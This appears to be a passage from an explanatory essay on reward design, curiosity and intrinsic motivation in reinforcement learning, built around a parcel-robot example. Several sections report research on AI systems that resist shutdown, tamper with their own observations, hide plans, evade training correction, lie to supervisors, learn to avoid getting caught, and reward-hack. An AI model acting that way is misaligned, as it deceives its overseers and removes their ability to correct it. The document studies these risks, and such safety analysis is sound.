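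If M = 20 and ε = 0.01, a robot that always moves on spends an average of 100 steps waiting, one at the gate and one making the delivery. It earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 steps, or about 0.186 per step. A robot that stays at the gate forever earns −1 per step, which is the worst any policy can do because no state has a lower reward.

The gate has a low reward but a high value. Reaching it saves the robot an average of 100 steps of waiting. Each step is worth 0.186 under the best policy, so being at the gate is worth 18.63 more than being in the common state. Being at the delivery is worth 20 − 0.186 = 19.81 more than being in the common state.

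Marklund and colleagues say that a mistaken reward *conflates* reward and value if it is a mixture of the two:

mistaken reward = (1 − κ) × true reward + κ × value

Here κ (kappa) is the degree of conflation, which is above 0 and at most 1. The definition also lets the designer multiply the result by a positive number or add a constant, since neither changes which policy is best. With κ at 0.1, the mistaken reward at the gate is 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 18.63 = 0.96, so the parking fee becomes a positive reward.

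| Degree of conflation | Mistaken reward at the gate | Average mistaken reward for always moving on | Average mistaken reward for staying at the gate | True average reward of the policy that looks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 0.186 | −1 | 0.186 |
| 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.196 | −0.02 | 0.186 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.205 | 0.96 | −1 |

The policy that looks best changes when κ passes about 0.061. Below that value, the robot still delivers parcels normally. Above it, the robot stands at the gate forever because it can collect the smaller reward there on every step. The mistaken reward for a delivery is still 19.98, but the robot can collect it only about once in 102 steps.

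According to the theorem, for any degree of conflation above zero, every policy that maximises the mistaken reward has a true average of −1 if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With ε still at 0.01 and M at 2,000, a degree of about 0.011 is enough. The danger is much smaller when the robot can return to its real goal quickly. With M at 20 and ε at 0.5, the robot waits only two steps on average, and the degree would have to exceed about 0.63.

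Marklund and colleagues proved the theorem only for this example, but they expect trouble whenever the agent can't visit the most rewarding states often and can easily remain in a state that usually leads to reward but gives little itself.

The main concern is rewards that a system learns from people's choices. A common method shows a person two short sequences of events and assumes that the preferred one contains more reward. But people also consider what a sequence will lead to. Someone might prefer the robot at the gate to the robot in the common state because a delivery is about to happen. If people judge single steps in this way, the method learns the value function plus a constant, so the degree of conflation is 1. In the three-state example with ε at 0.01, this produces the worst policy whenever M is above about 1.01.

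Borja Ibarz and colleagues saw a similar failure in 2018, when they trained agents to play Atari games with rewards learned from people. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to climb a ladder to reach a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because the learned reward function gave it reward for being close to success.

The paper does not study subgoals that an agent sets for itself, so applying the theorem to them is an inference. An ordinary learning agent estimates the gate's value but does not add it to its reward. It learns from changes in value, so it benefits from reaching the gate but not from remaining there. A potential-based bonus works the same way, and is harmless even if the designer uses the value function as the potential. The stopping bonus in a reward-respecting subtask is not added to the main reward. The theorem would apply more directly if a designer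 rewarded the agent for every step it spent somewhere useful, or if a fault in the algorithm had the same effect.

### Parts with different signals

Parts of a single agent can also learn from different signals and come into conflict. In 2021, Steven Byrnes responded to *Reward is enough* by arguing that it is impractical to train every part of a mind with one reward. Byrnes's first example is a young bird learning to sing. The part of its brain that controls the song should get more reward for singing well. The part that divides the day between singing and looking for food needs nearly the opposite signal, because practice matters most when the song is bad. Byrnes reads research on songbirds as evidence that evolution gave the two parts separate signals.

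One reader replied that a good enough learner could manage with one reward. If its song earned 1 unit in the first minute and 2 in the second, it could guess that more practice would bring more, and keep singing to find out. As with the two levers, this is the value of information. But a bird has only one life to work this out, and a second signal lets it start practising before it understands why practice helps.

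Perception is a harder case for a single reward. Suppose a camper wakes to find a spider running towards them, and the fright adjusts their whole brain to make such an experience less likely. The camper might learn to close the tent, but their visual system might also learn not to recognise spiders, which would prevent the fright while leaving the spider there. Byrnes concludes that only some parts of an agent should learn from reward, and that perception should learn from whether it is accurate.

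With separate signals, the parts may work against each other. A walker can know that a footbridge is safe and still turn back out of fear. In Byrnes's main AI example, a system is trying to invent a better solar panel while talking to the people in charge. If the whole system is trained on one reward for progress on the panel, it may learn to mislead them whenever this helps the project. Byrnes would instead train the part that chooses words with a separate reward for clear and honest communication. The planning part might then treat that honesty as an obstacle and look for a way around it.

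Byrnes expects parts of an agent to work against each other by default, and thinks this may even be unavoidable. Still, an agent whose parts have different goals won't necessarily want to redesign itself so that they all share one, just as a person can own a chess program without wanting to change its goal of winning. But a skilled part of an agent might be able to affect things outside its own task, which a chess program can't do.

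A curious subtask is a part of this kind. If the parcel robot has a separate policy that seeks prediction errors, finding surprises was always that policy's end, so no means has become an end. The policy's degree of control can change, however. In OaK, a planner values options by the primary reward and decides when to use them. In a design where several parts compete directly for control, a curious part could gain influence while exploring helps and keep it after exploring stops helping.

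Parts of an agent can also learn different things from the same reward. Langosco and colleagues examined the two components of their CoinRun agent and found that the one that chose actions had learned to move right, while the one that estimated future reward had learned to value a particular place.

### When more learning corrects the agent

An agent that keeps learning can lose its attraction to something that no longer leads to reward. Suppose the parcel robot still estimates the value of being at its charger as 1, although the new battery has reduced the true value to 0. If each visit moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards 0, it falls below 0.1 after 22 visits. This happens only if the robot keeps visiting the charger and keeps learning. If the owner turned off learning before changing the battery, the estimate would stay at 1.

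Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when an agent learns a new goal and no longer encounters the old one. They trained agents to find an object with a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained most of them to find a different object. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. The same pattern appeared across 96 agents with two stages of training.

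A simplified version of their mathematical model explains why. The value of an object is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training changes only the colour and shape of the current goal, in equal steps, until the goal's value reaches a fixed target. Suppose the target is 2 and every value starts at 0:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
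| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

In the second row, the old goal is still worth 2, as much as the new one. Nothing in the second stage involved blue objects or diamonds, so nothing lowered their value. In the last row, the agent already liked red, so it had less to learn about crosses. It now values a red diamond at 2.5 and a red cross, its current goal, at only 2. In the real agents, too, a shared feature became more attractive and kept the new one from becoming as attractive as it otherwise would have. Brown and Young connect these effects with *loss of plasticity*, networks' tendency to get worse at learning new things as training goes on.

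In the model, the old attraction weakens if the second stage also contains the old object and gives no reward for it. Each time the agent goes for the old object, it misses the reward, and training lowers the value of that object's features. The parcel robot would unlearn its visits to the charger in the same way if they made it miss deliveries. If the charger happened to be on its usual route, the visits would barely affect its deliveries, and the attraction might go unnoticed until the robot moved to another town. The experiments are small, with one kind of network and one training run per sequence of goals, so they don't show how long such attractions last in larger systems.

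More training also does not help if the agent is still rewarded for the wrong thing. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language models in simple grid worlds designed to reveal safety problems, where the reward was an imperfect substitute for what the designers wanted. Reinforcement learning did not correct the failures. In the three-state example, more training on the mistaken reward would likewise make the robot stand by the gate more reliably.

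An agent that understood its training could deliberately prevent the correction. The robot could visit chargers only when doing so did not reduce its reward, so that training never weakened its interest in them. Hubinger and colleagues described this case. Adding unusual situations to training would not solve the problem if the agent could recognise them as tests.

### When planning corrects the agent

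A planner can react faster than a learner. Once the robot's world model includes the new battery, the planner can calculate, without first making 22 wasted visits, that a detour to the charger only delays the next delivery.

However, most planners look only a limited number of steps ahead and use stored values for later steps. Suppose a robot's next delivery is 10 steps away and worth 1, and the charger is two steps away in another direction with an outdated stored value of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, a planner that looks two steps ahead values the delivery at 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, and the charger at 0.81. It chooses the charger, even though its model of the battery is correct. To avoid this mistake, the robot has to update the stored value as well as the model.

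An agent can also check its subgoals before pursuing them. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes agents that propose targets and use a separate estimator to judge them. The estimator can reject a target that the agent has wrongly carried over from earlier training. But it has to judge whether and how the agent could reach the target, so it can fail in the same unfamiliar places as the rest of the agent. Checking whether targets are reachable also doesn't rule out those that are easy to reach but useless, such as the charger.

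Planning corrects a subgoal only if the agent still judges that subgoal by the primary reward. If the robot has come to value charging for its own sake, a better planner will help it reach the charger faster but won't stop it from charging more than the primary reward justifies.

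## Would an agent that values knowledge for itself be safer?

A parcel robot that has come to value its charger mostly wastes time. An agent that valued knowledge for its own sake would have a much larger ambition, and some people think it would be safer than an agent that wants reward. Part of their argument is that it would have less reason to deceive itself, since false information can satisfy an agent that wants a high number but not one that wants to find out what the world is like.

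### The delusion box

In their 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau gave several idealised agents a *delusion box*, any device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The parcel robot would have one if it could use its own program to alter the door scanner's signal, and so see a delivery at every step. The agents have unlimited computing power and consider every world that a computer program could produce. They differ only in how they score a history of actions and observations and how they weigh future scores.

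The reward-seeking agent uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to this, and r̄ the average reward it expects from ordinary work, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Ordinary work is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), so the box is better when

P > 1/(2 − r̄)

An agent that averages half the maximum reward will therefore start using the box by the time P passes two thirds. An agent whose goal depends on its observations will use the box to fake success, and one that scores points for correct predictions will use it to produce observations that are easy to predict.

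The *knowledge-seeking agent*, which Orseau devised, has the score

u(h) = −ρ(h)

Here h is the history, and ρ(h) is the total probability the agent initially assigned to the worlds consistent with that history. Every observation that rules out a world raises the score. The agent cares only about its score a fixed number of steps ahead, so it will accept learning little now to know more by then.

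Suppose the robot doesn't know whether each of three streets is open or closed, which makes eight equally likely worlds. Its score starts at −1. Visiting all three streets leaves only one possible world and raises the score to −1/8. If the robot instead programs the box to display "open" three times, it already knows what it will see, so it rules out no worlds and its score stays at −1. Ring and Orseau argue, without a full proof, that the best policy for this agent will not use the box consistently.

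*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* (Orseau, 2011) describes an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its whole world as well as possible. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that such an agent therefore doesn't have to balance exploring against exploiting.

The delusion box matters for safety because an agent that expects to use one has a reason to protect its access to it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that even the prospect of tampering with its reward later would give a capable reward-seeking agent a reason to stop people from switching it off, and to hide its plans until they no longer could. Ring and Orseau similarly conclude that if the environment can change an agent's code, then under certain conditions the best reward-seeking agent acts exactly like one whose only aim is to keep its code intact.

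The knowledge-seeking agent is only partly free of this problem. It aims for more than survival, but it still tries to prevent changes to its code because a changed agent might stop learning. It would also have a reason to resist being switched off by its owner.

The knowledge-seeking agent also has the noisy TV problem, because every random flash of the lamp halves the probability of the history and so raises the score. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this version entropy-seeking and contrasts it with an information-seeking version, which maximises information gain. They behave alike in worlds without chance, but in worlds with chance only the information-seeking version ignores noise.

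The computer scientist Bill Hibbard noted in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that the original argument also works only if the box cannot produce random observations. If the robot could program the box to toss coins, it might settle for watching them.

Hibbard's other objection was that hardly anyone wants an agent with such a specialised aim. The owner of a parcel robot, for example, wants parcels delivered. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) tries to prevent self-delusion in agents with many different aims by scoring the state of the world in the agent's learned model instead of its raw observations. The robot would then aim for a world in which, according to its model, the customer has the parcel.

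Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for general AI, because it alone behaves as its designers intended. But they don't ask whether that intended behavior, learning as much as possible, would be good for anyone else.

### Would a curious AI keep people around?

Elon Musk has argued that an agent that values knowledge for itself would be safer. When he launched the AI company xAI, Fortune (2023) reported his theory that a "maximally curious" and truthful AI is probably the safest kind, because a superintelligence would find a world with humans more interesting than one without them. In *Elon Musk*, a podcast interview with Patel from early 2026, he said that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would find it "much less interesting to eliminate humanity than to see humanity grow and prosper". He argued that removing people would free only enough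 resources for a tiny increase in the number of robots, and the AI would lose the chance to see how humanity develops.

Musk doesn't expect people to control an AI far more intelligent than they are. He argues in terms of probability, and thinks that giving an AI this mission is better than not trying.

Patel replied that people also try to understand the universe but haven't helped chimpanzees spread. Musk answered that people have at least set aside protected zones for them. When Patel asked whether that was the best humans could hope for, Musk said an AI with the right values would care about expanding human civilisation. This answer relies on values beyond curiosity. Patel also doubted that humans are the most interesting thing an AI could make from the same atoms, since it could build a million varieties of robot.

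The writer Scott Alexander, in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might scan everyone, run simulations that use few resources, and dispose of the originals. Or it might study human happiness until it had learned enough and then move on, as researchers have done with colonies of contented rats. Soares and Yudkowsky similarly argue in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, from If Anyone Builds It, that happy, free people are not a particularly efficient means of producing truths.

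Suppose an AI would learn 100 bits from watching a town in the first year, and half as much each year after that. If it cleared the site, it could build instruments there and learn 10 bits a year from them. It would learn more from the town for the first four years, but only about 6 bits in the fifth, so an AI that valued only knowledge would then clear the site. Musk's argument works if the AI keeps learning more than 10 bits a year from people, and if it couldn't learn even more from some other use of the site, such as running a fast simulation of the town.

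Alexander's second objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI this goal. Suppose developers reward an AI whenever it seems curious, and it uncovers lost cities and sends probes to distant moons. It may have learned to want certainty about the position of every atom in the solar system. That goal fits its behaviour in training, but the AI could achieve it most easily if the solar system were empty. The AI might also learn to value complexity for its own sake, which could lead it to favour random noise over people, since noise is more complex. Alexander would prefer an AI that follows orders, because its owner could order it to be curious and order it to stop if it began dissecting people.

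Musk also expects truthfulness to make AI safer, arguing that an AI with false beliefs can't discover new physics or build a rocket that works. Patel objected that physicists in Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union made real discoveries, and that an AI can be right about physics while lying to the people who supervise it. People usually want truths as a means to something else, as the forum essay *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful* points out, and an AI could build a working rocket while valuing truth only in that way.

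Musk's answer to lying was to develop tools that trace where an AI's thinking went wrong. Curiosity alone wouldn't prevent lying, because an agent with no reason to deceive itself could still have good reason to deceive people. Psychologists, for example, sometimes deceive their subjects when an experiment works only if the subjects don't know its purpose.

### A drive that developers may want anyway

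Steven Byrnes thinks developers will probably build curiosity into AI whether or not it is safe. He expects them to hand-code a curiosity drive into the reward function of future AI based on reinforcement learning, as researchers already do for some games, because they will find that the AI doesn't become capable without it.

He also expects the drive to make the AI less safe, because the AI may satisfy its curiosity even when doing so harms people. In his example, an AI finds him in a burning house. It cares about his welfare but is also very curious about what people say and do when they are on fire, so it is torn about whether to save him.

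This objection applies even to an AI with otherwise good values. Suppose saving a person is worth 10 to it, and watching the fire is worth β times an intrinsic reward of 20. The AI will watch the fire instead of saving the person if β is above 0.5. A designer could choose a smaller β, but to be sure it was small enough, they would have to know in advance the largest intrinsic reward the AI could ever get from watching a disaster.

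One participant in an online discussion argued that an AI needs curiosity to consider every way of saving a person. Byrnes answered that a capable AI only needs to want to save the person. He has read extremely boring books because they would help him do something he cared about, even though he was more curious about almost anything else. Similarly, a chess program doesn't need an innate drive to protect its queen, since it can learn when losing the queen leads to losing the game.

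Byrnes therefore agrees with Soares that a capable agent can explore purely as a means to an end. He disagrees about the early stages of learning, when the agent can't yet work out what exploring is good for. He suggests that developers could perhaps switch the drive off later without making the AI less capable. The other participant fears that the AI would then fail to notice changes, such as a fire hose it had overlooked. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable AI would notice and correct this failing itself.

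### Trying everything, including the fatal thing

A curious agent can do harm without finding harm interesting, because its exploration may require it to try every action. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied agents that seek reward but explore enough to be *asymptotically optimal*. In any world that a computer could simulate, including worlds with chance events, such an agent eventually does as well as possible from its current situation. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because an agent trapped in a pit can meet it by doing as well as possible there.

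Cohen and colleagues proved that, for any event, with probability 1 either the event occurs or the agent loses the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, they call the second outcome incapacitation, since an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose a great deal of ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The agent can't rule out any computable world in advance.
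- The real world offers no "heaven", meaning no course of action whose value approaches that of receiving the maximum reward forever.
- An event counts as within the agent's power if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which some fixed plan would cause the event with at least a certain minimum probability.

The proof shows that the agent has to keep trying everything. Suppose the robot has crossed a weak bridge nine times. One possible world matches the real one so far, except that a tenth crossing would bring maximum reward forever. To be optimal in that world too, the robot has to cross again, and the same argument applies after any number of crossings. If each crossing has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, it has a 37% chance of surviving 100 crossings and a 0.7% chance of surviving 500.

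Cohen and colleagues also proved a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time. Their conclusions cover all three best-known designs, even in a world that contains a heaven. One of these designs, Inq, explores more when it expects to learn more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) describes it as an agent that "gets distracted from reward maximization by its inquisitiveness".

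The event could be something other than the agent's destruction. If the robot repeatedly had the chance to flood the town, eventually either the town would flood or the robot would lose the power to flood it. The theorem includes no estimate of how long this would take, and a real agent might run for years without trying anything disastrous.

The theorem does not apply to an agent that gives up the guarantee. Suppose the robot can earn half a point per step on its usual street, or try a gate that gives 1 point per step once it opens for good. The robot assigns a 25% probability to the gate already being open, 25% to its opening later, and 50% to its never opening. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that 1 point per step forever is worth 1, trying the gate once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5, or about 0.59. Staying on the street is worth 0.5, so the robot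 should try the gate.

If the gate is still shut after 100 steps, the probability that it will ever open is below 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so a Bayes-optimal robot stops trying and may miss a gate that opens the next day. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable.

Their own remedy is an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, such as a person. At each step, Mentee either takes the action with the highest expected reward or hands control to the mentor. It is more likely to hand over control when it expects to learn more about the world or how the mentor acts. Because it starts with only a finite amount to learn, the probability of handing over control falls towards zero. In the long run, Mentee earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that Mentee's starting beliefs don't rule out the real world or the mentor's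 actual policy, and that Mentee doesn't plan further and further ahead as it ages.

The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares. Some squares gave rewards, and others were traps that, once entered, gave a penalty of 30 at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than the mentor and more than all three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

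Mentee is still not safe in general. Its exploration is only as safe as its mentor, and it can make a fatal mistake while pursuing reward if it wrongly treats an unfamiliar action as harmless. Cohen and colleagues compare the arrangement to childhood, when parents try to ensure that a child's mistakes lead to a broken arm rather than a broken neck.

### When the reward is control

A robot that maximises empowerment, its control over future states, has a direct reason to acquire keys, vehicles and money, and to stop people from switching it off.

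Researchers usually explain power-seeking as a means to other goals, since almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, argue that an agent can also seek power for its own sake. Suppose two regions offer the same immediate reward, but one gives the agent more possible actions. An agent that cares only about that reward is indifferent between them, while one that seeks empowerment chooses the region where it has more control.

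This example is convincing for agents with an empowerment reward, but Hayashi and Takahashi also claim that an ideal reward maximiser maximises empowerment. They define empowerment as the ordinary measure minus the distance between the agent's policy and the best policy, so it rises whenever the agent gets better at its task, even if its control over the world stays the same. They also treat empowerment as a form of curiosity, although an agent can learn about distant stars without controlling them. An agent that wanted to learn about stars might still seize land for telescopes, but then power would be a means to knowledge. The paper is purely theoretical.

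A designer could instead reward an assistant for increasing a person's empowerment. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) found 106 layouts of a simulated world in which an assistant that increased its user's empowerment reduced a bystander's. When the assistant maximised the sum of both people's empowerment, the bystander's rose in 52% of the layouts and did not change significantly in the rest. However, the user earned less reward.

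### A faulty reward or an unknown interest

A designer who distrusts curiosity might prefer to keep it subordinate to the primary reward. The agent's safety then depends on that reward. David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) predict an "era of experience", in which AI agents learn mainly by acting in the world instead of from human data. They suggest that a network could combine measurable signals into a reward for each agent. For a user who wants to get fitter, the reward might be based on heart rate, sleep and daily steps, and the user's feedback would adjust how these are combined.

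Byrnes objects that a powerful agent could exploit every mixture of this kind. It might force the user to exercise or to give good feedback. A clever way of choosing among combinations of 100 signals doesn't help if every combination is dangerous. In *Reward Function Design*, he calls the range of options "a 100-dimensional snake pit". Silver has suggested that the agent would change course once it noticed that people were distressed. Byrnes replies that a sufficiently capable agent would anticipate this correction and plan around it, as it would any other obstacle.

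Punishing bad behaviour has a related flaw. Suppose a robot gains 1 point from a lie but loses 5 if its owner finds out, which happens one time in ten. Lying is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points on average, and a lie that the owner could never detect is worth the full 1. The robot may therefore learn to avoid getting caught instead of to avoid lying. Byrnes calls rewards that depend only on behaviour and its visible results "behaviorist", and he expects them to produce AI that schemes.

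Curiosity is one of the few existing rewards that are not behaviorist, because it depends on what the agent already knows. An agent can't earn this reward just by looking curious to its owner. But the reward doesn't take people's welfare into account, so it does not solve the problem that concerns Byrnes. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that researchers think too narrowly about what a reward function could be, and he includes curiosity among the many ideas they should study.

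The alternative is to let the agent keep interests it has learned, even when they conflict with the reward. People do this when they refuse a highly rewarding drug because they dislike the idea of becoming addicted. Some people with an alcohol problem even take medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which in effect edits their own reward. This seems admirable in a person, but in an AI it would make it harder for the designer to predict what goals it will end up with.

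Byrnes describes a choice between over-sculpting and under-sculpting an agent's desires. In over-sculpting, the reward keeps shaping the parcel robot's desires forever, so the result depends on errors in the reward. A robot that comes across the faulty scanner once will learn to stand there collecting points. In under-sculpting, the owner stops this learning early, so the result depends on what the robot happened to learn first and on how it extends those interests to situations it has never met. A robot that has learned to head for customers will never learn to seek out the scanner, but one that has learned to head for porch lights will never learn to head for customers instead.

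Byrnes thinks stopping all such learning at once is too crude, and looks to human compassion for a more selective method. In his account, people learn what others' suffering is like when the others are physically present. When nobody is there, this learning pauses, but they still feel compassion, so the thought of a distant friend in pain is unpleasant. Most people therefore don't gradually learn to betray absent friends, even when they could get away with it.

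Byrnes doesn't yet know how to build a reward function that works this way. He also expects developers would have to find the right strength for each drive by trial and error, and a test could mislead them. For example, an AI that learned compassion among other AIs might feel it for AIs but not for humans.

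## Does an agent need one primary reward at all?

Evolution presumably set the strength of animals' drives by trial and error, as Byrnes expects developers to do for AI. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: An Evolutionary Perspective* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues simulated that process. Their experiments led Barto to place intrinsic and extrinsic reward on a continuum. The experiments also suggest that an agent's reward shouldn't always match what its designer wants.

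### What the designer wants and what the agent feels

The designer judges the agent's whole life by its *fitness*, such as the number of worms it eats. The agent never receives this score. It learns from a reward, and the designer looks for the reward function r that leads to the highest average fitness:

r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that learns from r in a randomly chosen environment, and F(h) is its fitness. The search includes the obvious reward of 1 per worm, so the best reward can't do worse than that, but it can do much better.

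In one experiment, a simulated bird lived for 10,000 steps on a grid of nine squares, divided into three dead-end corridors. A worm lay at the end of one corridor. Each time the bird ate it, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two. The bird could see a worm only from the same square. Its reward was

r = β₁ × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The β₂ term is 0 for something the bird did one step ago and close to 1 for something it hasn't done for a long time. The table gives averages over 200 environments.

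| Reward | β₁ (eating) | β₂ (novelty) | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, so the bird moves at random | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Eating only | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The bird that received reward only for eating did far worse than one that moved at random. It planned with a world model that recorded only its position, whether it was hungry and whether there was a worm on its square. The model could not record that the bird had just found a corridor empty, so it kept predicting worms where the bird had eaten before, and the bird usually got stuck. The novelty reward kept the bird searching, even though its model was just as wrong.

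The novelty reward partly made up for the bird's lack of memory. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked wouldn't need the reward. If the corridors join only at the end away from the worms, it could eat a worm about every nine steps, while the best bird in the experiment needed about 24. Singh and colleagues conclude that a major function of intrinsic rewards is to compensate for agents' limits, such as short lives and poor models. They cite the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a creature that fully understood the world would do best by wanting only descendants, but one that doesn't does better if it also wants food and sex.

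A potential-based bonus couldn't have helped this bird. Such bonuses cancel out, so they leave the best policy unchanged, and according to the bird's faulty model, the best policy was the one that got it stuck.

In another experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version the boxes stayed empty for the first half of its 20,000 steps. The best reward function made opening a box slightly less unpleasant than ordinary hunger, so the agent practised on empty boxes and was ready when the food came. Some other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents spent too little time eating. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions to find a good balance, and few designers could run that many tests on a real robot.

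### An agent that picks its own goals

*Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025) describes an agent that replaces its goals as it learns, unlike the bird, whose reward function stays the same for life. Each goal is a state, and while the agent has that goal, its reward is 1 in that state and 0 anywhere else. The agent chooses among goals with a *subjective function*, a score that depends on the agent itself, including what it has already learned.

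Gershman's proposed score is the *expected prediction error*. While the agent pursues a goal, its prediction error at each step is

δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

where Rₜ is the reward for that goal and V̂ is the agent's estimate of a state's value for reaching it. A positive error means that things are going better than the agent expected. The goal's score is the discounted sum of the errors the agent can expect:

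U = E[δ₀ + γδ₁ + γ²δ₂ + …]

This is a telescoping sum, like that of a potential-based bonus. Only the rewards and the first estimate remain, so

U = V(s₀) − V̂(s₀)

where V is the true value. A goal attracts the agent by as much as the agent underestimates it. The terms cancel only if the estimates stay fixed, or change slowly, while the errors add up.

Suppose the parcel robot is two steps from a gate and its discount factor is 0.9. The true value of its position is then 0.81. It estimates the value of its own position at 0.3, the next one at 0.5 and the gate at 0.6. If the pursuit ends at the gate, the errors are 0.15, 0.04 and 0.4. Their discounted sum is 0.15 + 0.036 + 0.324 = 0.51, which equals 0.81 − 0.3. After practice, the estimates are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, and every error is zero. The robot can still reach the gate, but the errors no longer give it an incentive to go there.

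An agent may still have reason to prefer a valuable goal it has mastered to a worthless one. Gershman therefore offers a mixed score, with a weight α between 0 and 1:

αV + (1 − α)U = V − (1 − α)V̂

| Goal | True value | Estimated value | Expected prediction error | Mixed score, α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open an unfamiliar gate | 0.81 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Deliver a parcel by a familiar route | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.18 |
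| Climb a wall that is too high | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Find a short cut it has overrated | 0.20 | 0.50 | −0.30 | −0.20 |

The robot prefers the gate to the delivery unless α is above 0.85. Once it has learned the value of everything, the mixed score ranks goals by their true value, and the delivery comes first. The robot may never learn that much in a town too large to know completely, so this design is risky for an owner who mainly wants parcels delivered.

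Gershman cites experiments by Chu and Schulz (2023) with four- and five-year-olds as evidence that people choose goals in a similar way. In the first, some pencils on a wall were within easy reach and others required a jump. When adults told the children to fetch a pencil, most took an easy one, but children invited to make a game of it tended to jump. In the second, a box of stickers stood at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. Children told to get the stickers all walked straight to the box, but most of those invited to play followed the spiral.

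Gershman suggests that children at play choose goals with less predictable results, which teach them about their own abilities. The experiments show that children invent goals and pursue them sensibly, but not that expected prediction error guides their choice, since a child who wanted learning progress, or simply enjoyed jumping, would behave the same way.

A more distinctive prediction is that an agent will avoid information likely to disappoint it. Gershman points to people at risk of Huntington's disease, who tend both to underestimate their risk and to avoid the genetic test. An agent rewarded for any prediction error would seek the result, good or bad. Gershman's agent seeks pleasant surprises, unlike a knowledge-seeking agent. In a 1974 experiment, pigeons preferred an option that gave food half the time to one that always gave it, if coloured lights announced the outcome in advance.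 Gershman explains this by supposing that they underestimated the reward. The theory can therefore explain both seeking and avoiding information, so testing it requires a separate measurement of what the animal expects.

In practice, the agent doesn't know the true value. If the robot knew that its estimate for the gate was 0.51 too low, it could correct the estimate without going there. Instead, it needs an indirect sign of how wrong the estimate is, such as how quickly it has improved at similar goals, and that comes close to learning progress. Gershman says the framework is not yet a practical algorithm, and that any agent of this kind can be redescribed as an ordinary one with a more detailed state. The robot's goals change, but it still has a single rule for scoring them.

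### Reward as progress towards a goal

Other researchers define reward itself in terms of goals. Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, start from what they call the reward paradox. Nature doesn't award points as a video game does, so an animal has to work out the value of a sensation such as the taste of an apple.

They propose that people have *setpoints*, or desired levels, for learned goals such as financial stability as well as for bodily needs such as food. If D is the distance between a person's current state and all these setpoints, reward is the reduction in that distance:

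Rₜ₊₁ = Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁

Suppose the parcel robot has setpoints of 10 for battery level and 10 for completed deliveries, and it is currently at 4 and 2. The gaps are 6 and 8, so the straight-line distance to the setpoints is √(36 + 64) = 10. Charging by two units reduces the distance to 8.94, for a reward of 1.06. Making two deliveries reduces it to 8.49, for a reward of 1.51. The robot gets more reward for reducing the larger gap, so its priorities shift as the gaps change. The designer still affects the balance between charging and deliveries by choosing the units. Like the robot built on Hull's theory, this one can gain no more reward once it reaches both setpoints.

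Some people seem to work towards setpoints. Juechems and Summerfield cite taxi drivers who tend to go home after earning a fixed amount, even when customers are plentiful. In one of their experiments, people stocked a virtual zoo whose income depended on whichever animal it had fewer of, lions or elephants. The players gave about equal weight to the size of each offer and to the imbalance between the animals. Because the game rewarded balance, the result can't show that people would balance their goals without that reward. Juechems and Summerfield also accept that people do some things purely because they like them, such as eating more dessert when full.

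*A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines reward as a signal that "measures the agent's performance with respect to its current goal". Under this definition, two skiers on the same slope can find different events rewarding if one is looking for friends and the other is racing. People can also treat a completely new outcome as a success as soon as it fits their goal, without first learning that it leads to food or money.

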